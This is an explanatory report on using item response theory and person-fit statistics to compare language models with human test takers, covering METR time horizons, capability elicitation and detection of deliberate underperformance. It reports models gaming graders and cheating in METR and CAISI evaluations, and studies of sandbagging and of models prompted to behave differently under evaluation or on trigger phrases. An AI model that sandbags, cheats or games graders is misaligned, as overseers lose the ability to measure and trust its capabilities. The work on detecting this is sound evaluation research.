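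The six models also tended to solve different items. If a single visual ability determined success, a stronger model should solve most of the items that a weaker one solved. Each model had nine or fewer successes, so chance could explain much of the mismatch. Still, "has an image" is probably too broad a feature for a regression, and an analyst would learn more by separately labelling items that require counting, following a path or judging a position.

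## What a mismatch does to claims based on test scores

Suppose a language model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly on a professional exam written for people. If different questions are hard for people and models, the 80% score is still accurate, but the model's percentile among human test takers only compares total scores. Separate evidence is needed to show that the model can do tasks that are easier for people than the ones it did, or that it will succeed at the job the exam leads to.

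### A score on these items

The score of 80% depends only on the number of right answers, so ranking the items differently by difficulty would not change it. If the 100 questions are a random sample from a larger pool, the model's score on the whole pool is probably between 72% and 88%.

A benchmark score doesn't extend to a pool with a different mix of easy and hard items, but Sun and colleagues proved a limit on how much a change of mix can alter the gap between two models' scores. They place items on a difficulty scale from 0 to 1. Let *W* be the average distance the benchmark's items would have to move along that scale to match the user's intended mix, and let *L* be the fastest rate at which the gap between the models changes with difficulty. The gap on the benchmark then differs from the gap on the intended mix by at most *L* × *W*. With *L* = 0.5 and *W* = 0.1, the limit is five percentage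 points, so a six-point lead can't become a deficit. When the intended mix was an even spread of difficulty, *W* was at least 0.1 for 10 of the 25 benchmarks they examined.

This limit helps only if the gap changes gradually with difficulty. The gap between people and a model may not change gradually, because two items that people find equally hard can differ greatly in difficulty for the model. *L* is then so large that the limit rules out almost nothing.

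### A place among people

Items A to F, which illustrated the two orderings, also show how much the choice of items matters. Suppose a model has ability 1.0 on items that work the same way for models and people. Item C is 1.9 logits harder for the model than for people of equal ability, item F is 1.7 logits easier, and the other four work the same way for both.

| Item | Difficulty for people | Difficulty for the model | Chance for a person of ability 1.0 | Chance for the model |
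| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | −1.5 | −1.5 | 92% | 92% |
| B | −0.9 | −0.9 | 87% | 87% |
| C | −0.3 | 1.6 | 79% | 35% |
| D | 0.3 | 0.3 | 67% | 67% |
| E | 0.9 | 0.9 | 52% | 52% |
| F | 1.5 | −0.2 | 38% | 77% |

One tester uses only items B, C and D. The model's expected score is 0.87 + 0.35 + 0.67, or 1.89 out of 3. A person with an ability of 0.27 would have the same expected score, so the tester places the model at 0.27 on the human scale. Another tester uses items D, E and F. The model's expected score is 1.96, which corresponds to an ability of 1.57 because people find these items harder.

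The model's scores on the two tests are almost the same, 63% and 65%. But if people's abilities follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the model is at the 61st percentile on one test and the 94th on the other. Longer tests with the same mix of items would make each tester more confident in their estimate, but the estimates would still disagree.

With all six items, the estimated ability is 0.96, close to 1.0, because the two shifts nearly cancel. But the model still doesn't perform like a person of that ability, who has a 78% chance of answering C correctly and a 37% chance on F. The model's chances are 35% and 77%. The value of 1.0 is also relative, since it depends on using the other four items as anchors.

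### Models scored with human item parameters

Fang, Oberski and Nguyen (2025), in *PATCH! Psychometrics-AssisTed BenCHmarking of Large Language Models against Human Populations*, put four models on the scale of TIMSS 2011, an international study of school mathematics and science. They used the 88 published mathematics items for eighth-graders and the official item parameters. The human results came from 56 countries and regions, typically with about 4,000 students in each. The researchers gave each model 11 slightly different versions of the instructions, marked the answers by hand with the official rubrics, and calculated the model's ability under each version. They averaged the 11 estimates, giving more weight to the more precise ones.

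GPT-4V, the strongest of the four, scored above every country's average. Its lead over South Korea was statistically significant in percentage of correct answers (*p* below 0.01), but not on the IRT scale (*p* = 0.24). Fang and colleagues reject the claim of superhuman performance based on the IRT result. However, the comparison is with the average Korean student, so even with a significant lead, the model would have scored below many students. The model's margin of error is also probably too small, because all 11 ability estimates come from one model answering the same 88 items.

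The main analysis relies on TIMSS's own item-fit checks, which used students, and doesn't test whether the items keep their difficulty for models. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that a test validated only on people may not be valid or fair for models, but argue that it is still better than an unvalidated one. That is true for ambiguous wording and wrong answer keys, which are problems for both people and models. But validation on people does little to support placing models on the human scale, since items C and F could both be flawless.

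Brazil's secondary-school examination, the ENEM, allows a larger test because the government publishes the item parameters and every candidate's answers. In *Evaluating Large Language Models through Multidimensional Item Response Theory*, Taschetto and Fileto scored ten models on 358 items from 2022 and 2023 with the official 3PL parameters. O4 Mini answered 84% correctly and GPT-4o 75%, but their estimated abilities were 1.74 and 1.73.

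The 3PL model can produce such a result because it gives right answers different weights. At a given ability, the weight of an item is

$$w = a\,\frac{P^*}{P}$$

where *P*\* is the chance of success without guessing and *P* is the chance with guessing. Take an item with five options, a guessing floor of 0.2 and a discrimination of 1. Its weight is 0.97 if it is two logits easier than the respondent's ability and 0.40 if it is two logits harder, since a right answer to a hard item may be luck. A respondent who solves hard items but misses easy ones therefore gets a lower ability than the raw score suggests.

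That is sensible for a person, but a model with a different difficulty ordering may solve the "hard" items because they are easy for it. In that case, the formula treats correct answers based on knowledge as lucky guesses. This could explain O4 Mini's result, but so could high discriminations on the items it missed.

The results for mathematics are stranger. GPT-4o's accuracy of 29.5% corresponds to 13 of 44 items and Llama 4 Scout's accuracy to 12, yet GPT-4o's estimated mathematics ability was −0.42 and Scout's was 0.80. Either Scout's few right answers fell on unusually informative items or something is wrong with the estimate. Plots of item fit would help to decide which, but Taschetto and Fileto leave them to future work.

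Both studies could have included a simple check that needs no new data. The analyst splits the items into those people find easy and those people find hard, then estimates the model's ability from each half. If the human parameters hold for the model, the two estimates should agree within their margins of error. Säuberli and colleagues' comparison with the human item curves is a finer version of this check.

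In *Examining the Behavior of LLM Architectures*, Locatelli, Miranda and colleagues (2024) compared how GPT-3.5, GPT-4, the Brazilian model MariTalk and students from eight socioeconomic levels spread their answers over the ENEM's five options. They did not use IRT. The models' answers were most similar to those of the wealthiest students, who averaged 77% correct, compared with 47% for the poorest. But they were similar mostly because the wealthier students were right more often. Locatelli and colleagues conclude that the models' answers represent no group of students.

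### Easier tasks after harder ones

Someone who can solve hard algebra problems can nearly always solve simple ones, so examiners don't need to ask many simple ones. In the Rasch model, a person with a 50% chance of answering item F correctly has an 86% chance on the easier item C. The model in the example has a 77% chance on F but only a 35% chance on C, so its success on F is a bad reason to trust it with C.

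*Larger and More Instructable Language Models Become Less Reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024) tested models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families on tasks such as addition, anagrams and science questions. Items that were easy for people were generally easier for the models too. But even the larger models, and those with more training to follow instructions, had no range of easy items that they always got right. Older models often avoided a question they couldn't answer, while newer ones more often gave a plausible wrong answer.

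Those models are long out of date, and failures on easy items have become rarer. On Humanity's First Exam, the best models now miss only a few percent of the questions on a single try. Rare failures still matter if an evaluator skips the easy tasks because a model succeeded on harder ones. The most influential measure of AI progress over the past two years illustrates the problem well because it orders tasks by how long they take people.

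### Human completion time as a difficulty scale

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, describes a model's ability by its *time horizon*. If a model has a 50% time horizon of four hours, METR predicts that it will succeed half the time on tasks that take a skilled person four hours. The model usually works much faster than the person.

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the method with 170 tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. They timed skilled professionals on most of the tasks and took the geometric mean of the successful attempts as the task's length, *t*. They ran each model about eight times on each task, then fitted

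$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\ln h - \ln t)}}$$

Here *h* is the model's 50% horizon and β is the steepness of its curve. The formula resembles the 2PL model, with ln *h* as the ability and ln *t* as the difficulty, except that the slope varies by model rather than by item. Ordinary IRT estimates each task's difficulty from the models' successes and failures. Kwa and colleagues instead use how long each task takes people, which assumes that tasks that take people longer are also harder for models.

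Human time predicted model success well overall on METR's tasks, and its logarithm accounted for about 80% of the variation in the tasks' average success rates across models. But the tasks ranged from one second to 30 hours, and human time is much less informative within a narrow range. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always solved about a third, never solved another third, and sometimes solved the rest.

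METR later expanded the set to 228 tasks, but by May 2026 it was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In November it published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update whose full title adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. The update includes much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The longest tasks are also the hardest to time, and METR already had to use expert estimates instead of measured times for 29% of the 228 tasks.

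#### Failures on short tasks

Occasional failures on easy tasks distort the horizon. In a March research note, METR (2026) took the results of Claude Opus 4.6 and changed every failure on a task shorter than 15 minutes to a success. Although this improved the model's record, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The original curve was shallow because it had to fit the failures on short tasks, and a shallow curve also predicts more successes on very long tasks. Without those failures, the curve became steeper, and the 80% horizon nearly doubled to more than two hours.

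Fitting other reasonable curves lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raised their 80% horizons by up to 100%. METR notes that these changes mostly fall within its published confidence intervals, which often extend by a factor of two in each direction.

#### Where human time stops predicting difficulty

The formula also assumes that difficulty for models rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped this assumption and reanalysed METR's 228 tasks and 26 models. They gave each task a difficulty of its own, as in a Rasch model, and linked it to human time through a flexible curve *f*:

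$$\text{difficulty} = f(\ln t) + \text{family effect} + \text{task effect}$$

The family effect covers groups of similar tasks, and the task effect covers whatever else makes a task unusually hard or easy for its length. A model's horizon is roughly the time at which *f* reaches the model's ability.

The curve is close to a straight line over most of the range but almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes. In that region, knowing how long a task takes a person hardly helps predict whether a model will succeed. Moving from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. On held-out tasks, the new estimates did better on average than the straight line on all 12 measures Nguyen and Fithian used. Most of the improvement came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes.

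They also plotted the models' abilities without converting them to human time. After rescaling, these abilities matched METR's horizons almost perfectly, with an R² of 0.996. So METR's chart may be a good record of how models rank and how far apart they are on this set of tasks, even where the conversion to human minutes is poor.

A flat region is also a problem for predicting human task times from model difficulty. *BRIDGE* (2026) makes such predictions using a difficulty scale based on models' answers, to avoid the cost of timing people on every new benchmark. If tasks that take people 2 and 30 minutes are about equally hard for models, such a method can't distinguish them from the models' answers.

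#### Criticism of the human times and the tasks

How long a task takes a person depends on who does it. When Kwa and colleagues tested some of METR's own software issues, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. The AI agents' success rates were consistent with the contractors' times but lower than the maintainers' times would predict. A task that takes a contractor four hours could take a maintainer 13 to 48 minutes, so an employer who reads a four-hour horizon as half a day of an experienced employee's work would expect far too much from the model.

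The times are noisy even among similar people. METR estimates in its March note that 80% of individual attempts fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, included this uncertainty and found that counting failed human attempts would raise the horizons by 28% to 47%. METR (2026) had defended leaving these attempts out in a January reply to critics, arguing that people often failed for irrelevant reasons. In the same reply, METR put more weight on the rate of growth than on any single horizon. ErnestScribbler's analysis supports that, since the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation. Stronger professionals may have attempted the harder tasks, which could change the doubling time, but this is untested.

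Changing the tasks can change the horizon much more. METR's January reply reports horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer tasks than for software tasks, partly because models perceive images poorly. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applies the method to mathematical programming problems. It finds the horizons useful for ranking models but warns that they depend on the human baseline, the kind of task and the mix of attempts.

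Even expanding a task set can stretch the scale. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, compared seven models' horizons on METR's original and expanded task sets. On a logarithmic scale, the new horizons rose 1.21 times as fast as the old ones (confidence interval 1.02 to 1.39). If one model's horizon was four times another's on the original set, it would be about 5.3 times as long on the expanded set. Seven models is a small sample, but this is the same effect as in the example with items B to F, on a measure that forecasters use.

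METR agrees with its critics that a model's success on hard tasks does not guarantee success on easier ones. It wrote in its January reply that a time horizon of a given number of hours does not mean people can delegate all shorter tasks to the model. Some work is worth automating only if the model succeeds at least 98% of the time, and METR has too few tasks to measure horizons at such high success rates.

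### Success at the job

An examination predicts people's success at work partly because the abilities it tests are correlated with others that it doesn't test. Suppose a job requires both legal knowledge and judgement about which of a client's problems matter, but the examination tests only legal knowledge. If the two have a correlation of 0.6 among people, someone two standard deviations above average in legal knowledge will on average be 1.2 standard deviations above average in judgement.

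Legal knowledge and judgement are correlated in people because of how people learn and who chooses to sit the examination. A model with the same legal knowledge could have any level of judgement. Its score can therefore fail to predict how well it would do the job, even if every item works identically for people and models, because the examination leaves out parts of the job.

AI agents' success rates on real work can vary widely by type of task. *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (OpenAI, November 2026) estimates that in October OpenAI's agents completed 46% of the research tasks they received that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Their success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs but 25% for writing code that serves models to users. A single score for "research ability" would not show this difference of 2.4 logits, though some of it may reflect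 differences in length between the two kinds of task.

METR's curve for Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February, implies a success rate of about 70% on three-hour tasks. The agents and the tasks both differ, so the gap between 70% and OpenAI's 46% has no single explanation. But it shows that success on one set of three-hour tasks is a poor guide to success on another. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear success criteria, whereas work inside a company often depends on unwritten context. Kwa and colleagues found that models did worse on "messier" tasks of the same length, although they improved at a similar rate on both kinds.

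Judgement is one of the clearest gaps. Newsroom America reports that models had to design new AI evaluations for METR's November update, and that METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Someone who knew only the models' coding results would probably have expected better.

*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026) examined a much wider range of jobs. People with relevant work experience judged more than 12,000 pieces of work that 41 models produced for tasks based on over 6,000 descriptions in O\*NET, the US government's database of occupations. The models succeeded only slightly less often on tasks that take people longer, including within groups of occupations such as management and social services. Human time was a much weaker guide to difficulty here than in METR's software tasks. The study covers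 only tasks that a language model can do wholly or partly in text, so it doesn't show that models can do whole jobs.

An employer who wants to know whether a model can do a job should test it on a sample of tasks from that job, including dull and easy ones, and grade the results as they would an employee's work. Exams written for people can still help the employer choose which models to try.

### When human difficulty is the right measure

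Human difficulty remains the right measure for questions about people, such as which of a model's mistakes they can catch. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues also asked people to check the models' answers, and found that they often overlooked errors on difficult questions. Even among easy questions, there was no range of difficulty in which people reliably spotted every error. A company that plans to have staff review a model's work needs to know which questions are too hard for the staff, and it can't learn that from difficulty for models.

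The label should then describe how hard the answer is to check, which may differ from how hard the question is to solve. A person may need an hour to find the factors of a large number but only a minute to check them by multiplying. Checking a long legal summary may take as long as writing it, because the reviewer has to read every document to notice an omission. The direct way to get these labels is to plant errors in a sample of answers and record how many the reviewers find.

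Human time is also the right unit for the labour that a model saves. A task that takes a person eight hours is worth eight hours of wages, however hard it is for the model. To estimate the hours saved, an analyst can multiply those eight hours by the model's measured success rate on that kind of task, then subtract the time people spend on instructions, checking and repairs.

Users decide what to give a model partly by what they would trust a competent colleague to do, and they are less likely to check work that looks simple. Developers can therefore look for the failures most likely to surprise users by sorting the model's errors by human difficulty and starting with the easiest items.

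## Using unexpected failures to check capability elicitation

A model may fail items that people find easy and pass much harder ones for several reasons. The evaluator may have tested the model badly, for example with software that couldn't read its answers. The model may be deliberately underperforming, which researchers call *sandbagging*. It may have seen the hard items in training, in which case its passes, not its failures, are misleading. Or different items may be hard for the model than for people. The first two possibilities matter most for *capability elicitation*, the effort to get a model's best possible performance, because both make the score too low.

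*Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic studies of AI capabilities, argues that a capability claim is only about one testing configuration unless the researchers report how they elicited the performance. An unexpected failure is a reason to check whether another configuration would have given a different result.

### The order of checks

The first step is to read the transcripts of the unexpected failures. This takes little effort, and it can immediately explain a failure if the model gave the right answer in a form that the scorer rejected. In *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, the UK AI Security Institute reviewed 6,390 transcripts from its own tests and found refusals and faulty tool use, neither of which shows that a model is unable to do the task.

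Unexpected passes need reading too. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, searched the logs of its agent evaluations and found models that had come across solutions or gamed the grader. METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June and detected a higher rate of cheating than for any other public model it had tested in the same set-up. The model's 50% time horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating attempts as failures, 71 hours if it discarded them, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR considers none of these figures robust. Discarding the attempts also left no data on several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model.

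Reviewing only the failures biases the result upwards, because it finds only the faults that lowered the score. METR acknowledged this in its November 2025 evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. After reviewing failed runs by hand, its staff identified seven problematic tasks, some of which were ambiguous or assumed tools that the agent lacked. Removing them raised the model's time horizon from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 28 minutes. GPT-5's horizon also rose by 28%, so the comparison between the two models hardly changed. A fairer review would include some ordinary passes and failures and hide the scores from the reviewer.

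The second step is to fix any problems found in the transcripts, such as missing images, answers cut off at the token limit, unreadable answers or broken tools. The third is to repeat the test with better prompting and more resources. UK AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* includes carefully written prompts and external tools among the many ways to improve a trained model's performance. METR tried two other *scaffolds*, the software that lets a model act as an agent, and both seemed to do worse than its own. It also allowed 32 million tokens per attempt, but tokens beyond the first 5 million helped only modestly. Negative results like these are worth publishing because they are some evidence that the original set-up wasn't limiting the model's performance.

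The evaluator should rerun the whole test, not just the failed items. Suppose a model has a 50% chance on each of 20 items and passes 10. If the evaluator reruns only the 10 failures and keeps the better result, the score rises to about 15 even if elicitation has not improved.

The last step is to re-estimate the model's ability and check whether it still does worse on the easy items than their difficulty for people predicts. Suppose one group of items is 2 logits easier for people than another, and a model passes 40% of the easy group and 70% of the hard group. Its log-odds of success are 1.25 lower on the easy items, when they should be 2 higher, so the shortfall is 3.25 logits. After the fixes, it passes 85% of the easy items and 75% of the hard ones. Its log-odds are now 0.64 higher on the easy items, which reduces the shortfall to 1.36 logits. More than half of the original shortfall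 therefore came from the way the evaluator tested the model. If both groups had improved by the same number of logits, the model's estimated ability would have risen, but the shortfall would still be 3.25 logits.

If the gap closes, the first test was too weak, but the model was not necessarily holding back. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team could not reliably identify which of another team's models were underperforming. Better prompting did not reliably recover the hidden performance. Training on a correct demonstration did so consistently, but it sometimes also raised the scores of models that had not been holding back.

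If the model still fails items that people find easy and passes ones they find hard, the evaluator can check whether it saw the hard items in training by giving it new versions of them. If it passes these too, and still fails the easy items under every reasonable set-up, the order of difficulty probably does differ between the model and people. The model could still be underperforming deliberately in all of these tests.

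### The person-fit statistic lz

A *person-fit statistic* measures how improbable one respondent's pattern of answers is, given the respondent's estimated ability. One of the most popular is *l*z, which Drasgow, Levine and Williams introduced in 1985. It takes the log-likelihood of the observed answers, subtracts the value expected at that ability and divides by the standard deviation. For right-or-wrong items, this simplifies to

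$$l_z = \frac{\sum_i (X_i - P_i)\,w_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i P_i(1 - P_i)\,w_i^2}}, \qquad w_i = \ln\frac{P_i}{1 - P_i}$$

Here *X* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and *P* is the IRT model's predicted chance of success. In the Rasch model, the weight *w* is θ − *b*. Passing an item that is easy for the respondent raises *l*z, and passing one that is hard lowers it. A strongly negative value means the answers fit the respondent's ability badly.

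Items A to F from the earlier examples have human difficulties of −1.5, −0.9, −0.3, 0.3, 0.9 and 1.5. A respondent who passes any three of them has an estimated ability of 0. Their chances of success on the six items are 82%, 71%, 57%, 43%, 29% and 18%, and the weights are 1.5, 0.9, 0.3, −0.3, −0.9 and −1.5. Multiplying each chance by its weight and adding the products gives an expected total of 1.38, with a standard deviation of 1.02.

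| Items passed | Sum of their weights | Minus the expected 1.38 | *l*z |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A, B, C (the three easiest) | 2.7 | 1.32 | +1.3 |
| A, B, F | 0.9 | −0.48 | −0.5 |
| D, E, F (the three hardest) | −2.7 | −4.08 | −4.0 |

Among respondents who fit the Rasch model perfectly and pass three of the six items, only about one in 700 would pass exactly the three hardest, but about a third would have a pattern at least as odd as passing A, B and F. Six items are therefore too few to flag a mixed pattern as unusual, even one with a pass on the hardest item and a failure on C.

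Adding items helps only slowly. Suppose a test has 20 items at each of the six difficulties, and a model passes every item as hard as A, B or F and fails the rest. Its *l*z is −2.1, which is low but not extreme for such a strange record. The unexpected passes on the hardest items lower the statistic, but the model's very regular answers at most of the other levels raise it. An evaluator who suspects a particular group of items should compare the model's success on that group directly with the predicted success.

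These calculations treat the ability as known. In practice, the analyst estimates it from the same answers, which makes *l*z vary less than a standard normal variable. Cut-offs taken from the normal distribution then flag too few respondents. Tom Snijders published a correction in 2001, and Sinharay (2026), in *Simplicity Above Elegance*, derives a simpler form of it. The numerator stays the same, and for the Rasch model the variance under the square root becomes

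$$\sum_i v_i w_i^2 - \frac{\left(\sum_i v_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i v_i}, \qquad v_i = P_i(1 - P_i)$$

Psychometricians call the corrected statistic *l*z\*. In the worked example the subtracted term is zero because the difficulties are symmetrical around the ability. The term matters more when most of the test is easy for the respondent, as is often the case for strong language models taking exams written for people. On a long test with the same mix of difficulties, a respondent who passes five sixths of the items has an *l*z\* about 1.8 times the uncorrected value, so an *l*z of −1.0 becomes −1.8.

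### Why the reference group decides the meaning

The same answers can look odd or ordinary, depending on whether the analyst uses human or model difficulties. For language models, items A to F had difficulties of −1.4, −1.0, 1.6, 0.2, 0.8 and −0.2, so A, B and F were the easiest. A model that passes only those three has an *l*z of −0.5 against the human difficulties and +1.2 against the model difficulties. A model that passes only A, B and C has an *l*z of +1.3 against the human difficulties and −0.6 against the model difficulties.

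Misfit against item parameters estimated from people shows that a respondent doesn't answer the way people do. This can help catch a student who copies answers from a chatbot, but it is weak evidence of bad elicitation because a well-tested model may misfit too. When the parameters come from other models, misfit shows that a model's results differ from those expected of a model with its ability. The cause could be a testing fault that affected only this model, but it could also be sandbagging, training exposure or an unusual training history. If every model in the calibration had the same testing fault, the estimated difficulties would reflect it and no model would stand out.

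### Chatbots measured against students

*Applying Item Response Theory to Distinguish Between Human and Generative AI Responses* (Strugatski and Alexandron, 2025) tested whether person-fit could reveal students who cheat with chatbots. The study used two human datasets that Zeinfeld and colleagues later analysed for DIF: the chemistry test and the university entrance examination, from which it took 20 items. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each answered both tests 20 times.

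They used four statistics that don't require fitting an IRT model. The simplest, *G*, counts the item pairs where a respondent passed the harder item and failed the easier one. For the three patterns in the worked example, *G* is 0, 3 and 9. *G*\* rescales this count to run from 0 to 1. *U3* also runs from 0 for a perfectly ordered pattern to 1 for a completely reversed one, and *ZU3* is its standardised version.

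When runs of one chatbot made up 5% of the respondents, all four statistics were significantly higher for the chatbot than for the students. This was true of every chatbot on both tests. The *p*-values were below 0.00001, but their calculation assumes that 20 runs of one chatbot are 20 independent respondents. The result is better read as showing that three chatbots each had a pattern unlike most students'. The chatbots also differed from one another, with GPT-4o the most distinctive on the chemistry test and Gemini on the entrance examination.

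The differences shrank as the share of chatbot answers grew. At 25%, *ZU3* no longer separated any chatbot from the students on either test, while *G* still separated GPT-4o and Claude on the chemistry test. The number of students had fallen from 380 to 60, which makes any difference harder to detect. But the gap between the averages also narrowed, probably because the chatbots' answers had begun to affect which items counted as easy. An analyst comparing models with people can avoid this by calibrating the items on people's answers alone.

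Some of the misfit may have come from weak elicitation. Strugatski and Alexandron uploaded each test as a document, asked only for the final answers, and marked skipped or unrecognisable answers as wrong. This design was reasonable because they were imitating a student who cheats. To measure how much the set-up contributed, someone would have to repeat the tests one question at a time, with room for working, and see whether the misfit statistics fell.

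*Identifying Generative Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Use on Multiple-Choice, General Chemistry Exams* (Sorenson and Hanson, 2024) applied the Rasch model to ChatGPT's answers on 20 university exams. The study used five semesters of student responses and nearly 1,000 questions, according to Florida State University's *New FSU research shows statistical analysis can detect when ChatGPT is used*. ChatGPT always got certain questions right and others wrong, although its total scores looked like a student's.

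Sorenson and Hanson's main measure was *outfit*, which squares the difference between each answer and its predicted probability, divides by P(1 − P) and averages over the items. Passing an item with an 18% chance of success adds 4.5 to the sum, while passing one with an 82% chance adds only 0.2. Outfit did not pick out ChatGPT at first, but it did much better once they fixed the ability scale using questions that most students answered correctly and then refitted the results. A chatbot that misses some of these questions probably gets a low ability estimate, which makes its passes on hard questions more surprising.

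With the threshold set to catch every ChatGPT attempt, the false-positive rate was below 0.1 on most of the exams. A rate just under 0.1 would wrongly flag nearly 20 of 200 honest students, although Florida State University quotes Hanson as saying that the rate was almost zero.

### Models measured against other models

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used other language models as the reference group in their August 2026 study of eight safety benchmarks and 192 models. They fitted a 2PL model to each benchmark because item discriminations varied by roughly a factor of ten. With a Rasch model, some respondents might have seemed to misfit only because of this variation.

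For the person-fit test, they used 196 harmful requests from HarmBench. They prompted models to behave differently under evaluation, then checked whether *l*z flagged the changed runs without data on the same model's normal behavior. The change applied to every item (*uniform*), to one category of harm (*targeted*), or only to items containing a trigger phrase (*triggered*).

They set the cut-off so that it flagged 10% of the 171 unaltered models.

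| Change in behaviour | Runs | Flagged by *l*z |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Targeted | 31 | 90% |
| Triggered | 30 | 97% |
| Uniform | 31 | 35% |

With so few runs, the 95% confidence intervals are wide, at about 75% to 97% for targeted changes and 21% to 53% for uniform ones. The rate for uniform changes also varied from 18% to 70% depending on the prompt. The cut-off was an *l*z of −0.87, compared with −1.28 under a standard normal distribution. The difference fits Sinharay's account of why normal cut-offs flag too few respondents, though it may also arise because the unaltered models helped to set the item parameters.

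*l*z misses most uniform changes because a model that shifts by the same amount on every item looks like an ordinary model of a different ability. To catch these changes, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues compared the model's ability on a 40-item test with an earlier estimate. Uniform changes moved the estimate by a median of 1.69 logits, compared with 0.24 to 0.35 for selective ones, and this comparison flagged 84% of the uniform runs. Together, *l*z and the comparison caught 94% to 97% of runs of each kind. The 10% false-positive rate applies only to *l*z, and adding a second check normally produces more false alarms.

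Their other test requires a record of the model's earlier answers. It compares the new answers item by item with those of known models, which can reveal that a provider has replaced the model behind the same name. Using 500 items, this "fingerprint" test correctly identified 13 of 14 distinct models. A model's answers vary between runs, so the analyst has to know how much disagreement is normal. The median disagreement was 2.8% of items on one benchmark and 25% on another, where small changes in wording could alter the score. One service disagreed with its own answers from two months earlier on 33.6% of items, when repeated sampling would have produced about 2%. An evaluator who sees a sudden drop in a model's score should consider whether the provider has replaced the model before suspecting the prompts or deliberate underperformance.

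In a post about the study, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues give the same rates of 90%, 97% and 84%, but they attribute the 94% to 97% figure to the fingerprint test. The paper attributes it to person-fit and the ability comparison combined. The paper's version is more reliable because the paper describes the calculation.

None of these results measures how well person-fit detects hidden *capability*. The items record whether a model behaves safely, and the prompts raised safety scores by telling the models to be especially cautious, so the models were concealing their normal behavior rather than their abilities. A model hiding its skill at chemistry would have to fail items it could pass, and its choice of items might leave a different pattern. The researchers also note that models trained to underperform may be harder to catch than prompted ones.

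A flag is only a reason to investigate. If 5 of 200 models were sandbagging selectively, a test that caught about 93% of them and had a 10% false-positive rate would flag about 24 models, only five of them sandbagging.

Calibrating on models can also help identify passes a model shouldn't have achieved. Land and Bikel checked which models agreed with answer keys that appeared to be wrong. One *reward model*, a model trained to score other models' answers, agreed with 78% of these keys, compared with 38% for other reward models. It may have seen the benchmark data in training, or its developers may have tuned it too closely to this kind of benchmark. Land and Bikel point out that the responses alone aren't enough to distinguish these explanations.

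### Few evaluations use difficulty patterns

Published evaluations from 2025 and 2026 that use a difficulty pattern to detect weak elicitation are very hard to find. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used the most similar method, but they planted the changes themselves and studied safe behaviour. In its GPT-5.1-Codex-Max evaluation, METR looked for sandbagging by examining 81 transcripts with the model's reasoning. An automated monitor flagged seven, all of which were false alarms. METR also checked that the overall result agreed with other benchmarks and the developer's expectations, but it did not test whether the model unexpectedly failed easy tasks.

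*Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) observes that most work on sandbagging tries to recover hidden capability, not to detect underperformance from the answers. It borrows a test that neuropsychologists use to detect feigned symptoms such as memory loss. Someone guessing on 40 four-option questions should get about 10 right, and would get three or fewer right only about once in 200 attempts. A score that low suggests that the person knows the answers and is avoiding them. But when the small language models in the study were told to underperform, they tended to favour certain answer positions instead of avoiding the right answer. Counting how often a model picks each position is a useful extra check, although a formatting fault could produce the same bias.

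Difficulty patterns also don't reveal a common kind of weak elicitation, in which a fault mainly affects hard items. Suppose a model could pass every item from A to E, but a low token limit cuts it off on D and E, which need longer working. It passes A, B and C, and its *l*z is +1.3, the best possible fit for three correct answers. The fault will look like low ability, as will missing tools or too little time to reason. Person-fit is better suited to detecting faults that affect easy and hard items alike, such as a scorer that can't read fractions.

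Evaluators could test a model properly, then introduce known faults one at a time and record which ones *l*z detects. They could start with a token limit, a missing tool and a broken answer reader, since each is easy to switch on and off.

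## Whether a language model can be treated as a test taker

Treating a language model as a test taker assumes that it belongs to some population, that it answers independently of other test takers, that its ability stays fixed during the test, and that the ability scale measures something about it. Testing organisations ensure much of this for people by choosing who takes the test and under what conditions, but for language models each assumption needs its own evidence.

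### What a list of models represents

If a testing organisation draws 4,000 eighth-graders at random from a country's schools, the standard error of an item's estimated difficulty shows how far the estimate is likely to be from the item's difficulty for all eighth-graders in that country. A list of language models, however long, is not a sample from any such population. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026) note in *Position: Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests* that the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models, lists about 4,500 models, but many of them derive from very few pretrained ones.

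A shorter list of models may consist of a few companies' product lines. *OpenGameEval* (Turkel, Sun and colleagues, 2026) had 13 models from four providers attempt 84 tasks in a game engine, 16 times each, and fitted a 2PL model to the results. Differences between providers accounted for 79% of the variance in ability. When the researchers shuffled the provider labels, the providers' share averaged 25%.

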